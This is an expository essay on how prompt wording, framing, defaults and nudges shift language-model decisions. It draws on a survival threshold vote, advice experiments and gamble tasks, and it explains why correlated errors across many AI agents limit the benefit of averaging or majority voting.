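The two answers tie for any odd number of voters, which undercuts Soave's argument about the size of the electorate. With about eight billion voters and the same complete uncertainty, the chance of casting the deciding vote is about one in eight billion, but about four billion lives depend on it. Multiplying the two gives about one-half, the same as on the other side. To show that blue is wrong for someone who counts all lives equally, Soave would need a reason other than the number of voters to think that blue will probably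 lose and that the result won't be close.

### How wording can change expectations

If the right vote depends on what others will do, a prompt may change the answer by changing what an agent expects them to do. Wang and Zhang cite *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking. In his best-known example, two people have to meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place. Many choose Grand Central Terminal because they expect the other person to think of it too. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point. It needn't be better than the alternatives, as long as each person expects the others to notice it.

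The threshold vote has two safe ways to coordinate, and a prompt can make either one stand out. "Everyone will survive" presents a B majority as the group's plan. "You will survive" suggests that each person will look after themselves, and a reader who expects this should avoid B. Unusually, agents running on one template all see the same cue, even though they cannot discuss it.

Economists have tested whether labels work by changing what people want or what they expect. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) used the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Participants were more likely to cooperate when the experimenters called it the Community Game than when they called it the Stock Market Game. The difference vanished when only one participant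 controlled her own action, and also when the players moved one after the other.

Bernold (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, explains why the order of moves matters. If the word "Community" made people want to cooperate, it should do so whether they moved simultaneously or in turn. But a label can work through guesses about the other player's move only when the players move simultaneously. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that such labels are coordination devices, which influence beliefs more than preferences.

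Later results are consistent with both. In the same 2023 study's public goods games, framing had mixed effects, and preferences and beliefs each helped to predict who cooperated. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), participants contributed more when the game was called Wall Street than when it was called Community, the opposite of the usual pattern. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' expectations of one another. An operator therefore can't safely predict a label's effect from its tone.

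In the threshold vote, a purely selfish voter should choose A whatever she expects others to do, because A is never worse for her. A change in expectations can therefore move a voter to B only if she also cares about the people who might die, or about voting with the majority. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a similar combination of expectations and preferences in the prisoner's dilemma, where a label may make people more likely to expect cooperation, and so lead those who are willing to return it to cooperate themselves.

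With that much concern for others, the models' answers to both wordings could be correct, given how the other models answer. The voter who counts all lives equally should choose A if she reads the personal-survival wording and expects 4.3% of the others to choose B. She should choose B if she reads the group-survival wording and expects 68.8% of the others to choose it. Both answers are correct, even though the rules and her values are the same, because she accurately expects the others to vote differently under each wording.

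There is no direct evidence that the models reasoned this way, because Wang and Zhang didn't ask them to predict the vote. That would be easy to do, and if the models predicted the same share for B under both wordings, the explanation would be wrong.

It is also unclear what an informed prediction would be. The prompts ask the model to imagine being a living person, so the relevant voters are people. YouGov's poll suggests that most would choose B, at least under a group-style description. The prediction would be more uncertain if the other voters were language models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that, among 25 models playing a large set of games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those games differ from this vote, but if beliefs about B ranged as widely, they would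 fall on both sides of the 42% at which the better vote changes in the example.

### When every voter is a copy

Suppose instead that all 101 voters are copies of one model, given the same prompt and run at a temperature low enough that they all give the same answer. Everyone then lives, whether they all choose A or all choose B. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent in this position should reason as if its own choice settled what its copies do, but the disagreement makes no difference here. A wording that switched the whole group from A to B would produce a framing gap of 100 points but no deaths.

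A little randomness changes this. If each copy leans towards A but has a 10% chance of choosing B, about ten of the 101 will choose B and die. If each copy leans towards B but has a 10% chance of choosing A, about 91 will choose B and everybody will live. The advantage of aiming for B is that the group can survive many stray votes, and this advantage is strongest among agents known to resemble one another. In a mixed group, aiming for B is riskier than aiming for A, because a failed attempt to reach half can kill almost half the voters. Identical agents also lose this advantage if some of them receive one wording and some the other.

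### How much of the gap is bias

McKenzie and colleagues also question whether every choice has a single right answer. Standard theory requires preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. If she found them exactly equal, the smallest improvement to one would make her prefer it. In real dilemmas, a small improvement often doesn't decide the choice. A person torn between her own safety and loyalty to others won't resolve the conflict because someone offers her ten dollars to choose A. If her values don't rank the options, she does nothing wrong by choosing A after one description and B after another.

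People who are influenced by framing often think it is reasonable to answer the two wordings differently. McKenzie and colleagues gave participants both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, and about 20% of those they analyzed answered the two versions differently. On a scale from −3 to 3, those people rated the reasonableness of doing so at 1.3 on average. There are no such ratings for the 82 models, because Wang and Zhang never showed a model both wordings together.

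Unsettled values can't fully explain the results, because a voter with no preference might just as well choose at random, and the models were much more systematic. The 14 Claude models chose A 210 times and never B under the personal-survival wording, then B 200 times and never A under the group-survival wording. Their remaining replies made no clear choice. Something in the prompts determined their answers. The unclear replies don't explain the overall gap either, since B's share of the replies that picked an option rose 72 points, from 4.5% to 76.5%.

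All 64.5 points therefore measure sensitivity to the choice of prompt, but the number that represent mistakes is unknown and could be almost all of them. If a model has settled values, understands all four outcomes, and has the same expectation about the other voters under both wordings, a change of answer means that at least one of the two answers is wrong, unless the options are exactly equal in value. The wrong answers are the votes for B if the voter is selfish, but the votes for A if the voter gives all lives equal weight and expects a close result, so the gap alone doesn't show which wording produced the wrong answers.

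The number could also be close to zero, if the wording changed the models' expectations and they responded sensibly. To find out, an experimenter would have to spell out all four cases in both prompts, give the same forecast of the vote in each, and say that the prompt was chosen at random. Any remaining difference between the answers to the two prompts would be bias in the strict sense, provided the model was supposed to have settled values. For an agent working for an operator, those values are the operator's, and an operator who has already decided how to weigh personal safety against the group's would not want the prompt's emphasis to change that weighting.

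In most work that companies give to separate agents, there are fewer good reasons for an answer to change with the wording than in the threshold vote. A content moderator doesn't need to predict what other moderators will decide, because whether a post breaks the rules doesn't depend on their decisions. It may still take the wording as a hint about how strict the operator wants it to be, and it may be right. But if the operator meant nothing by the phrase, then whenever the wording changes the decision on a post, the decision is wrong under one of the two wordings.

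## How wording changes one model's decision

The survival vote used a single pair of prompts, and few operators will ask an agent to vote on its own survival. Other experiments have varied the wording of requests for medical and financial advice, of leading questions, and of forms with a number already filled in. In these too, models often changed their answers when only the wording changed, though seldom as completely as some models did in the vote.

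### Advice that depends on how the odds are stated

A treatment or investment with a 60% chance of success also has a 40% chance of not succeeding. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give the same advice whichever way the odds are worded. The study used 240 scenarios, 60 each in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights, each with four possible chances of success, from 20% to 80%. Two annotators checked that the two wordings of each scenario described the same decision, facts and consequences. Each model received one version at a time and had to recommend yes, no or uncertain.

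Across seven models, the recommendation changed in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons, or 32.4%. Only 42 of these changes were direct switches between yes and no. When the wording changed from success to failure, 1,301 answers went from uncertain to no and 681 went from yes to uncertain, so at least 92% of the changes were toward more negative advice. A shift into or out of "uncertain" can still matter. If an operator sends every uncertain case to a human reviewer, the wording affects how many cases the reviewer sees.

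| Model | Comparisons in which the recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Without GPT-4o-mini, the average would be about 27%.

Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so some of these changes could be random. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues ran three of the models three times on 32 scenarios, which they had reworded to sound more like conversation. Repeated runs of the same version disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while runs of opposite versions disagreed in 34.3%. Chance variation therefore explains only a small part of the effect. (With the original wording, the same three models changed their recommendation in 36.8% of comparisons on these scenarios. That is higher than the seven-model figure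 partly because GPT-4o-mini supplied a third of the answers.)

On average, responses to the failure wording also made the action sound riskier and directed the user more firmly. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model or version had produced them. The average rating for risk rose from 3.24 under the success wording to 3.51 under the failure wording, and the average for firmness rose from 3.23 to 3.55.

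The models' own risk ratings shifted most when success was unlikely. At a 20% chance of success, the failure wording raised the rating by 0.54 points, compared with 0.11 points at 80%. One possible reason is that the failure wording contains a large number in the first case (an 80% chance of not succeeding) and a small one in the second (20%).

It is hard to tell which recommendations were mistakes, because most scenarios don't specify how much the user values each outcome and may have no single right answer. A user who mentions the chance of failure may also be worried about it, which could justify a different recommendation. That justification is weaker when the phrase comes from an operator's template, because the template uses the same phrase whether or not the user is worried.

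### Leading questions

Wording can change a model's reply even when a question has a right answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) wrote 54,756 questions about 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed. The questions include "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" The facts are the same for both, so a model that understands the case should answer yes to one and no to the other.

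Kim and colleagues tested nine models with between 3.8 billion and 70 billion weights. They report that a model can have high average accuracy and still almost never answer every version of a case correctly. The test is strict because each case with yes-or-no questions has at least 54 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with random errors, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases. A score near zero therefore shows that errors are widespread, but not that wording pushes them in a particular direction.

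### Numbers already filled in

Agents often work with forms and settings that already contain a value. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested how strongly such defaults affect models in two four-player games. In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and each token is worth less as the group takes more. The group does best if each player takes about 11.5 tokens. Players who act in their own interest and expect the others to do the same each take about 18.4. The resource collapses if the group takes more than 92 in total. In the contribution game, each player gives between 0 and 30 tokens, and the group receives a benefit only if the total reaches 60.

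Each prompt gave a pre-filled number for the player's move, followed by one of four sentences about it. The researchers read the model's probability for each possible answer directly, so they didn't have to run each prompt many times. They defined net pull as the probability of the pre-filled number minus its probability when the prompt had no pre-filled number. For example, if a model's probability of choosing 18 were 0.10 with no pre-filled number and 0.80 with 18 filled in, the net pull would be 0.70.

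| Sentence about the default (here, 26) | Average net pull, extraction | Average net pull, contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

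All four sentences leave the choice open. The third stresses this most, and it had the weakest pull in both games.

A change in wording can abruptly change one model's decision, which averages don't show. When the default was 26, Qwen3.5-9B's probability of choosing it was 0.27 with the first sentence, 0.90 with the second, 0.00 with the third and 0.90 with the fourth. There is no strategic reason to take 26, and if four players each took 26, they would remove 104 tokens and destroy the resource. Llama 3.3 almost never took 26 with any of the sentences. But when the default was 18, its probability of taking 18 was 0.00 with the third sentence and at least 0.99 with the other three.

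Following a default can be sensible when the wording attributes it to a source that might know something, as "The system suggests 26" does. People also treat a recommendation as information. Treating the default as information doesn't explain Qwen's jump between the first two sentences, since both say only that the number is already there and that the player can change it. The second sentence, unlike the first, repeats the number, which might make Qwen more likely to choose it, but the third sentence repeats it too.

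Montero-Porras and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that wording matters more than which model receives it. In the extraction game, the averages for the four sentences range from 0.42 to 0.70, a difference of 0.28. For any one sentence, the results for different models and default values have a standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically lie from their average) of about 0.4, which is larger than that difference. In the contribution game, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B hardly responded to defaults. But the results do show that testing one sentence isn't enough to establish whether a model follows defaults.

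### Nudges and names

A default is one kind of nudge, which is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options. Cherep et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, adapted a decision task designed for people and tested defaults, suggestions, highlighted information and nudges calculated to help the player. The models were far more responsive than people, even to cues that only slightly changed people's choices. Their payoffs rose or fell depending on which choice the cue steered them toward.

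Following nudges can make a model look more capable than it is. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* reports that some models earned about as much as human players just by following the nudge, so how well they did depended on whether it pointed to a good option. An operator who tested an agent only with helpful defaults would see good results and might conclude that the agent was weighing the options.

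The description of a game can influence models, as the Community Game label influenced people. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite work by Engel and colleagues (2025) in which language models played differently framed versions of the prisoner's dilemma against one another. The framing effects could be strong and were similar in kind to those in people. Here too, a change in expectations could explain a change in answers.

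### Patterns in human writing

In these experiments, the researchers changed the wording and kept the model the same, which is good evidence that the wording caused its decisions to change. It is harder to establish why training produces models that respond this way, because most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models, which usually differ in many ways at once.

One explanation for these wording effects is the text that models learn to predict. People who write about losses often go on to describe risks taken to avoid them, as in the saying "desperate times call for desperate measures," an example given by Payne (2025) in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*. A model that learns which words tend to follow others could learn this association without anyone intending it.

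Payne tested five models, counting Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking as two. He wrote new scenarios so that the models couldn't recall the famous experiments, and ran each version 25 times per model. Every scenario offered a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with the same average payoff. In one scenario, a coach had to choose tactics with two minutes left in a championship game. When the game was tied, the models chose the safe tactic in 88.8% of their answers. When the team was 15 points behind, they chose the riskiest in 85.6%.

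A scenario about changing careers had the opposite result. The safe option received 41.6% of answers in the gain version and 87.2% in the loss version. A business merger scenario showed almost no difference. These results fit better with models learning separate habits for each topic, from the way people write about it, than with models learning a general rule that losses call for risk. Under a general rule, the effect shouldn't reverse when the topic changes.

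But the two championship versions describe different situations. A coach who is 15 points down with two minutes left has a good reason to gamble that a coach in a tied game lacks. The effect disappeared when Payne gave GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 purely mathematical versions, which suggests that the language was responsible. However, removing the story also removed the score, so we can't tell from this test whether the models were reacting to tone or responding reasonably to the situation.

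A test of this kind can show that words affect the answer, but even a perfect one can't show whether the model learned to respond to them during pretraining (learning to predict text) or fine-tuning (the later training as an assistant). To find out, researchers can give different pretrained models the same fine-tuning data and see whether the models' biases become alike. As its title indicates, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces cognitive biases to pretraining, with fine-tuning modifying them. It cites *Instructed to Bias* by Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, whose title links emergent bias to instruction tuning. Both could be right if pretraining supplies the associations and fine-tuning affects how strongly they influence an answer.

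### Answers without any working

The required answer format may also matter. Wang and Zhang asked for a single letter, and Montero-Porras and colleagues told the models to return only their choice and turned off reasoning in the GPT models. A model that answers immediately can't write down intermediate steps, so if the prompt leaves out a fact, such as what happens to those who choose B when B wins, the model has to infer it while calculating the first token of its answer. When a model writes out its reasoning, it can state the missing fact and then use it.

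Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, studied short answers using arithmetic problems, where a wrong answer is clearly a mistake. Each of the 300 problems compared two people's time, money or actions, and the model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. They worded each question in 14 ways. Some versions included one of the three answer words, either in the question or in a remark, such as that a person often spends more.

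The error rate for each answer word is how often a model chose that word when it was wrong. Even with neutral wording, the six models tended to answer "more", and the error rate for that word ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for the smallest Qwen model. Adding one of the three answer words to the prompt usually shifted errors toward that word. Models rarely chose "equal" by mistake under neutral wording, but its error rate rose as high as 94% when the prompt included it. Larger models generally made fewer of these errors but still made some.

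This pattern suggests that a model that must answer at once may rely on simple associations between words. The same could have happened in the threshold vote. In the personal-survival wording, "survive" appears in the sentence about choosing A, and the stated outcome of choosing B is death. In the group-survival wording, "survive" appears in the sentence about a majority for B. A model that just picked the letter closest to "survive" would choose A under the first wording and B under the second, which is how most of the models voted. Wang and Zhang didn't test this explanation, but a prompt that used "survive" equally often for both letters would help test it.

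Asking the models to reason step by step reduced their errors on the arithmetic problems. The improvement was more reliable when they could reason freely than when they had to put their reasoning and answer into a fixed data format. Many agents have to use such a format because other software reads their output.

Asking a model for an explanation may not make it reason before it chooses. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked models to choose between gambles and give either no explanation, one sentence or a brief mathematical explanation. Most models that normally answer directly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff more consistently when they added a sentence, but the mathematical explanation often helped less. The prompts asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation. A model that follows this order writes its choice first, so the explanation can't correct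 it.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues also compared reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, with conversational models, which usually answer directly. They tested 20 models, including several saved at different stages of training, and 360 people in the United States. Every person and model chose between the same three pairs of gambles. The researchers varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the odds were stated directly or shown through a list of past outcomes. Each model answered 324 questions ten times each.

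The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff. Their answers correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary player who always does this. For the conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. Changing the order of the two options strongly affected the conversational models' choices but hardly affected the reasoning models' choices.

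Ge and colleagues report a similar contrast for gain-loss framing, to which conversational models are highly sensitive and reasoning models are not. But their two versions describe different outcomes, whereas the disease problem describes the same outcomes in different words. In one question, the player chooses between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain gain of $3,500. In the loss version, the odds and amounts are the same, but the gains become losses. A sensible player should choose differently in the two versions, because the gamble is better on average when the amounts are gains ($4,000 against $3,500) and worse when they are losses.

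Their consistency measure accounts for this reversal by comparing the share choosing the gamble when the options are gains with the share refusing it when they are losses. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Player | Choice among gains | Choice among losses | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better average | Gamble | Sure loss | 1 |
| Follows the typical human pattern | Sure gain | Gamble | 1 |
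| Always avoids risk | Sure gain | Sure loss | 0 |

The measure therefore gives a perfect score to the classic framing pattern and rates a player who always avoids risk as completely inconsistent. This may help explain why people seemed less affected by framing than conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. A conversational model could score low because it reacts to the language of loss, or only because it prefers certainty.

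The evidence for the reasoning models is stronger because it doesn't depend on this measure alone. They nearly always chose the option with the better average outcome for both gains and losses, so the mention of losses didn't stop them from calculating. The experiment didn't test whether they would treat "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" alike.

### What mathematical training contributes

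To find out what separates the two groups, Ge and colleagues compared open models (whose weights anyone can download) that come in conversational and reasoning versions. They fitted a formula to each model's choices. One of its terms, decisiveness, measures how reliably a model picks the option it values more. A model with a decisiveness of zero chooses at random, and the researchers capped the value at 1,000. If one option is better by 0.01 on the formula's scale, a model with a decisiveness of 57 picks it about 64% of the time, while a model at the cap picks it almost every time.

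| Model | Version | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematical | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | Conversational | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B | Reasoning | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Conversational | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The exact numbers are uncertain, but the direction is the same in every pair. The two conversational Qwen models chose almost at random when the options were losses, but the mathematical and reasoning versions didn't. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups.

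Comparing two versions of a model is closer to a causal test than comparing unrelated models, but it leaves other explanations open. The developers, not the researchers, trained the models, and the versions in a pair can differ in more than mathematics. A reasoning version may also write out its working before it answers, so its advantage could come from the extra text rather than from anything training taught it about risk. A researcher could test this by making the reasoning version answer immediately, or by giving the conversational version as much room to work.

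The Olmo models provide more detail because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released versions from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, the reasoning version already had a decisiveness of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. The conversational version was built from this model, and after its own supervised fine-tuning it scored only 309 for gains and 130 for losses. Further training on conversational examples had apparently reduced this decisiveness.

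The next stage was preference tuning, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It barely changed the conversational model's scores, which moved to 320 and 142. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of this stage, which counts against the idea that preference tuning makes assistants less consistent. But when the Olmo-3-7B reasoning model had to work out the odds from past outcomes, its decisiveness rose after preference tuning from about 22 to 1,000 for gains and from about 11 to 824 for losses. The effect of a training stage may therefore depend on how the question presents the information.

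Mathematical training made the mathematical Qwen2.5 model reliable when the prompt stated the odds, but that skill did not carry over well when the prompt described the same gambles through past outcomes instead. The model's decisiveness fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to below 1 for losses. The larger Qwen3 reasoning model stayed close to its original scores.

### Where reasoning does not help

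Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that seemed insensitive to framing in the gambles, changed its recommendation in 32.6% of the comparisons in the advice experiment, more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The rate was 33.4% for GPT-5, a predecessor of GPT-5.1, which had seemed equally insensitive to framing in the gambles. Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote out a long reasoning trace, had the lowest rate but still changed its recommendation in more than a fifth of comparisons.

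The difference between the tasks may explain this. In the gambles, the prompt supplies every number needed to calculate the average payoff, and a model that does the arithmetic gets the same result however the options appear. In the advice scenarios, the model knows the chance of success but not how much the user wants it or how much failure would hurt. Reasoning can convert a 40% chance of failure into a 60% chance of success, but the model still has to judge whether 60% is enough, and the wording can influence that judgment. (Gemini's rate was only 14.1% on the 32 scenarios with conversational wording, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 32.0%, so the ranking of models isn't stable either.)

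Other results fit this explanation. In Payne's championship scenario, o3 and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4 shifted toward risk almost as much as the models that answered directly. Payne also found little connection between how often models calculated the average payoffs and how much the wording affected them. All three tactics had the same average payoff, so calculating it gave no reason to choose one over another.

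In the nudge experiments, Cherep et al. found that asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably make it less easily swayed. Some recent reasoning models came closer to human levels of sensitivity in certain settings, but inconsistently and with a lot of computation. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, offers a reason. Like people, agents use information about others as a shortcut for judging what is appropriate or accurate. An agent that thinks longer may still consider that information relevant, so more thinking doesn't necessarily remove its influence.

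Reasoning can also make a model more consistent by leading it to the selfish option every time. Ge and colleagues used as their standard an imaginary player that cares only about its own payoff. In the threshold vote, such a player would choose A under both wordings and so have no framing gap. This may partly explain why the gap was smaller among answers with visible reasoning. The title of Li and Shirado's 2025 paper, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, suggests the same concern. Universal selfishness is harmless in the threshold vote, but in the contribution game, four agents that consistently gave nothing under every wording would never reach the 60 tokens the group needs.

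## Why separate agents make the same error

Large groups often judge better than their members do, because individual errors are in different directions and cancel out. When a prompt's wording biases every agent in the same direction, that shared error doesn't cancel, and adding more agents only makes the group look more certain.

### What averaging removes

Suppose an insurer uses separate agents to estimate the cost of repairing a damaged car. Each estimate has three parts:

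estimate = true cost + shared wording error + the agent's own noise

The true cost is $1,000. The template asks how badly damaged the car is, and this wording raises the typical estimate by $60. Each agent's own noise, from random token sampling, typically moves its estimate by about $200, up or down.

Averaging n estimates divides the typical noise by the square root of n, because the random errors partly cancel. The $60 error is in every estimate, so it remains in the average.

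| Agents averaged | Typical noise left | Shared error left | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $60 | $209 |
| 100 | $20 | $60 | $63 |
| 10,000 | $2 | $60 | $60 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the wording error and the random error. With 100 agents, nearly all the error comes from the wording, so adding more agents barely reduces it. The average of ten thousand estimates has a margin of error of only a few dollars, but it is still $60 too high. The operator can't detect this error by comparing the estimates, because all of them contain it.

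A majority vote can be wrong more often than a single agent. Suppose a post should stay up, but the template's wording makes each content-moderation agent 60% likely to vote for removal. A majority of 101 agents would then be wrong about 98% of the time. If another wording made each agent 40% likely to vote for removal, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The change in wording lowers the error rate by 20 percentage points for a single agent and by about 96 points for the majority vote.

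### How many independent agents a group is worth

Pollsters have long faced a similar problem when they survey several people from the same household. Members of a household tend to resemble one another, so ten people from one household provide less information than ten people from different households. The formula pollsters use to account for this similarity also applies to agents.

Call the variance of a single agent's answer V. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) It covers everything that might have made the answer different, including the operator's choice of wording. A fraction ρ of V comes from what the agents share, and the remaining 1 − ρ comes from what differs between them. This fraction is the intraclass correlation. Averaging n agents shrinks only the second part, so the variance of the average is

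V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the agents were statistically independent, the variance would be V/n. The effective number of agents is the number of independent ones whose average would be just as uncertain:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of independent agents depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors. It equals the actual number, n, when ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. For values of ρ in between, it rises with n but never exceeds 1/ρ.

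We can apply the formula to the threshold vote by assuming that a coin toss selects one of the two wordings and every agent in the group receives it. A vote for B counts as 1 and any other answer as 0. Across both wordings, B received 1,198 of 3,280 answers, or 36.5%. Each wording's share lies 32.3 percentage points from that average, so the variance due to wording is 0.323 squared, or 0.104. The total variance of a single answer is 0.365 × 0.635, or 0.232. Dividing the first variance by the second gives a ρ of about 0.45.

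Ten agents are then worth 2.0 independent ones, 1,000 are worth 2.2, and no number of agents is worth more than 2.23. An operator who polled 1,000 agents would find that either about 4% or about 69% of them chose B, depending on the coin. Either figure misses the 36.5% average by 32 points, which is the typical error of a sample of 2.2 independent answers.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to estimates of what models choose on average across the two wordings. If an operator wants to know how models respond to one particular prompt, that prompt's effect is part of what they are measuring, and 1,000 answers from randomly chosen models count as 1,000 independent answers. The calculation also gives equal weight to just two, very different wordings. More similar wordings would give a lower ρ.

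The figure is too high in one respect, because it assumes that each agent is drawn at random from all 82 models, while most operators use a single model. If the agents share a model family as well as a wording, ρ is about 0.50 by Wang and Zhang's family totals, and the ceiling falls to 2.0. For copies of one model, ρ would be higher still. At a temperature low enough that the copies nearly always agree, a thousand of them provide little more information than one.

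Repeated runs of the same model are also far from independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether the answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times at a temperature of 0.7, under three different prompts. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. With the standard prompt, doubling the ratings to twenty would raise the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123 for the most repetitive model. Across all their tests, a margin of error that treated the ten ratings as independent would typically be 2.7 times too small.

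The ρ in that study measures how consistently a model repeats itself on the same item. It wouldn't reveal a prompt that made the model slightly more lenient on every item. An operator can therefore measure the correlation between repeated runs, correct for it, and still miss an error caused by the prompt's wording.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Replacing the copies with different models might reduce the shared error. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wisdom of the Machines*. They had GPT-4o-mini, a Qwen model and a Llama model estimate a person's weight, an object's weight or a product's price from a photograph, using 100 images for each task. They modelled each estimate as the true value plus an error and assumed that errors are nearly uncorrelated between models, so their mathematical model has no term for a shared mistake.

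In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it. The median of the three was closer to the true weight than any model's usual guess. On average, the median was more accurate than 68% of individual guesses. Repeatedly sampling one model at different temperatures cost more and brought no significant gain. The shared-error model predicts this, because resampling changes the noise but not the language model's own bias.

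The 68% is less impressive than it sounds. In the price task each model guessed once, so the median was always one of the three guesses, and at most one of the other two could be closer to the true price. The median would therefore do at least as well as two-thirds of the guesses, even if all three models erred in the same direction. It did at least as well as 69% of them without the product's title and 71% with it. Better information helped more. Adding the title cut the median's average error from 88% of the price to 45%, presumably because all three models had been unsure what the product was.

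Larger comparisons have found that models' errors are substantially correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. Each question on the smaller leaderboard had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. Models from the same company made the same mistake more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

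A majority vote can't remove a mistake that most of the voters make. In the 2026 benchmark from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

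Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number directly. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of pairs that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

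Better models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

| Group | Average error correlation | Effective number |
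|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added the five open models to six stronger ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed group's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three strong models in the table. The weaker models made different mistakes, but they also made more of them.

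Shared errors also distort statistical tests, as in the chi-square tests on the survival vote. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 questions from one category and tested whether the ten small judges preferred one set of responses to another. The result was significant in 79% of samples with every vote treated as separate evidence, and in 52% with each question counted once.

Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent models. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, and the correlation depends heavily on the choice of questions. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it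 a low probability, so their errors will be correlated even if they reasoned separately. A fair comparison would require people and models to answer the same questions.

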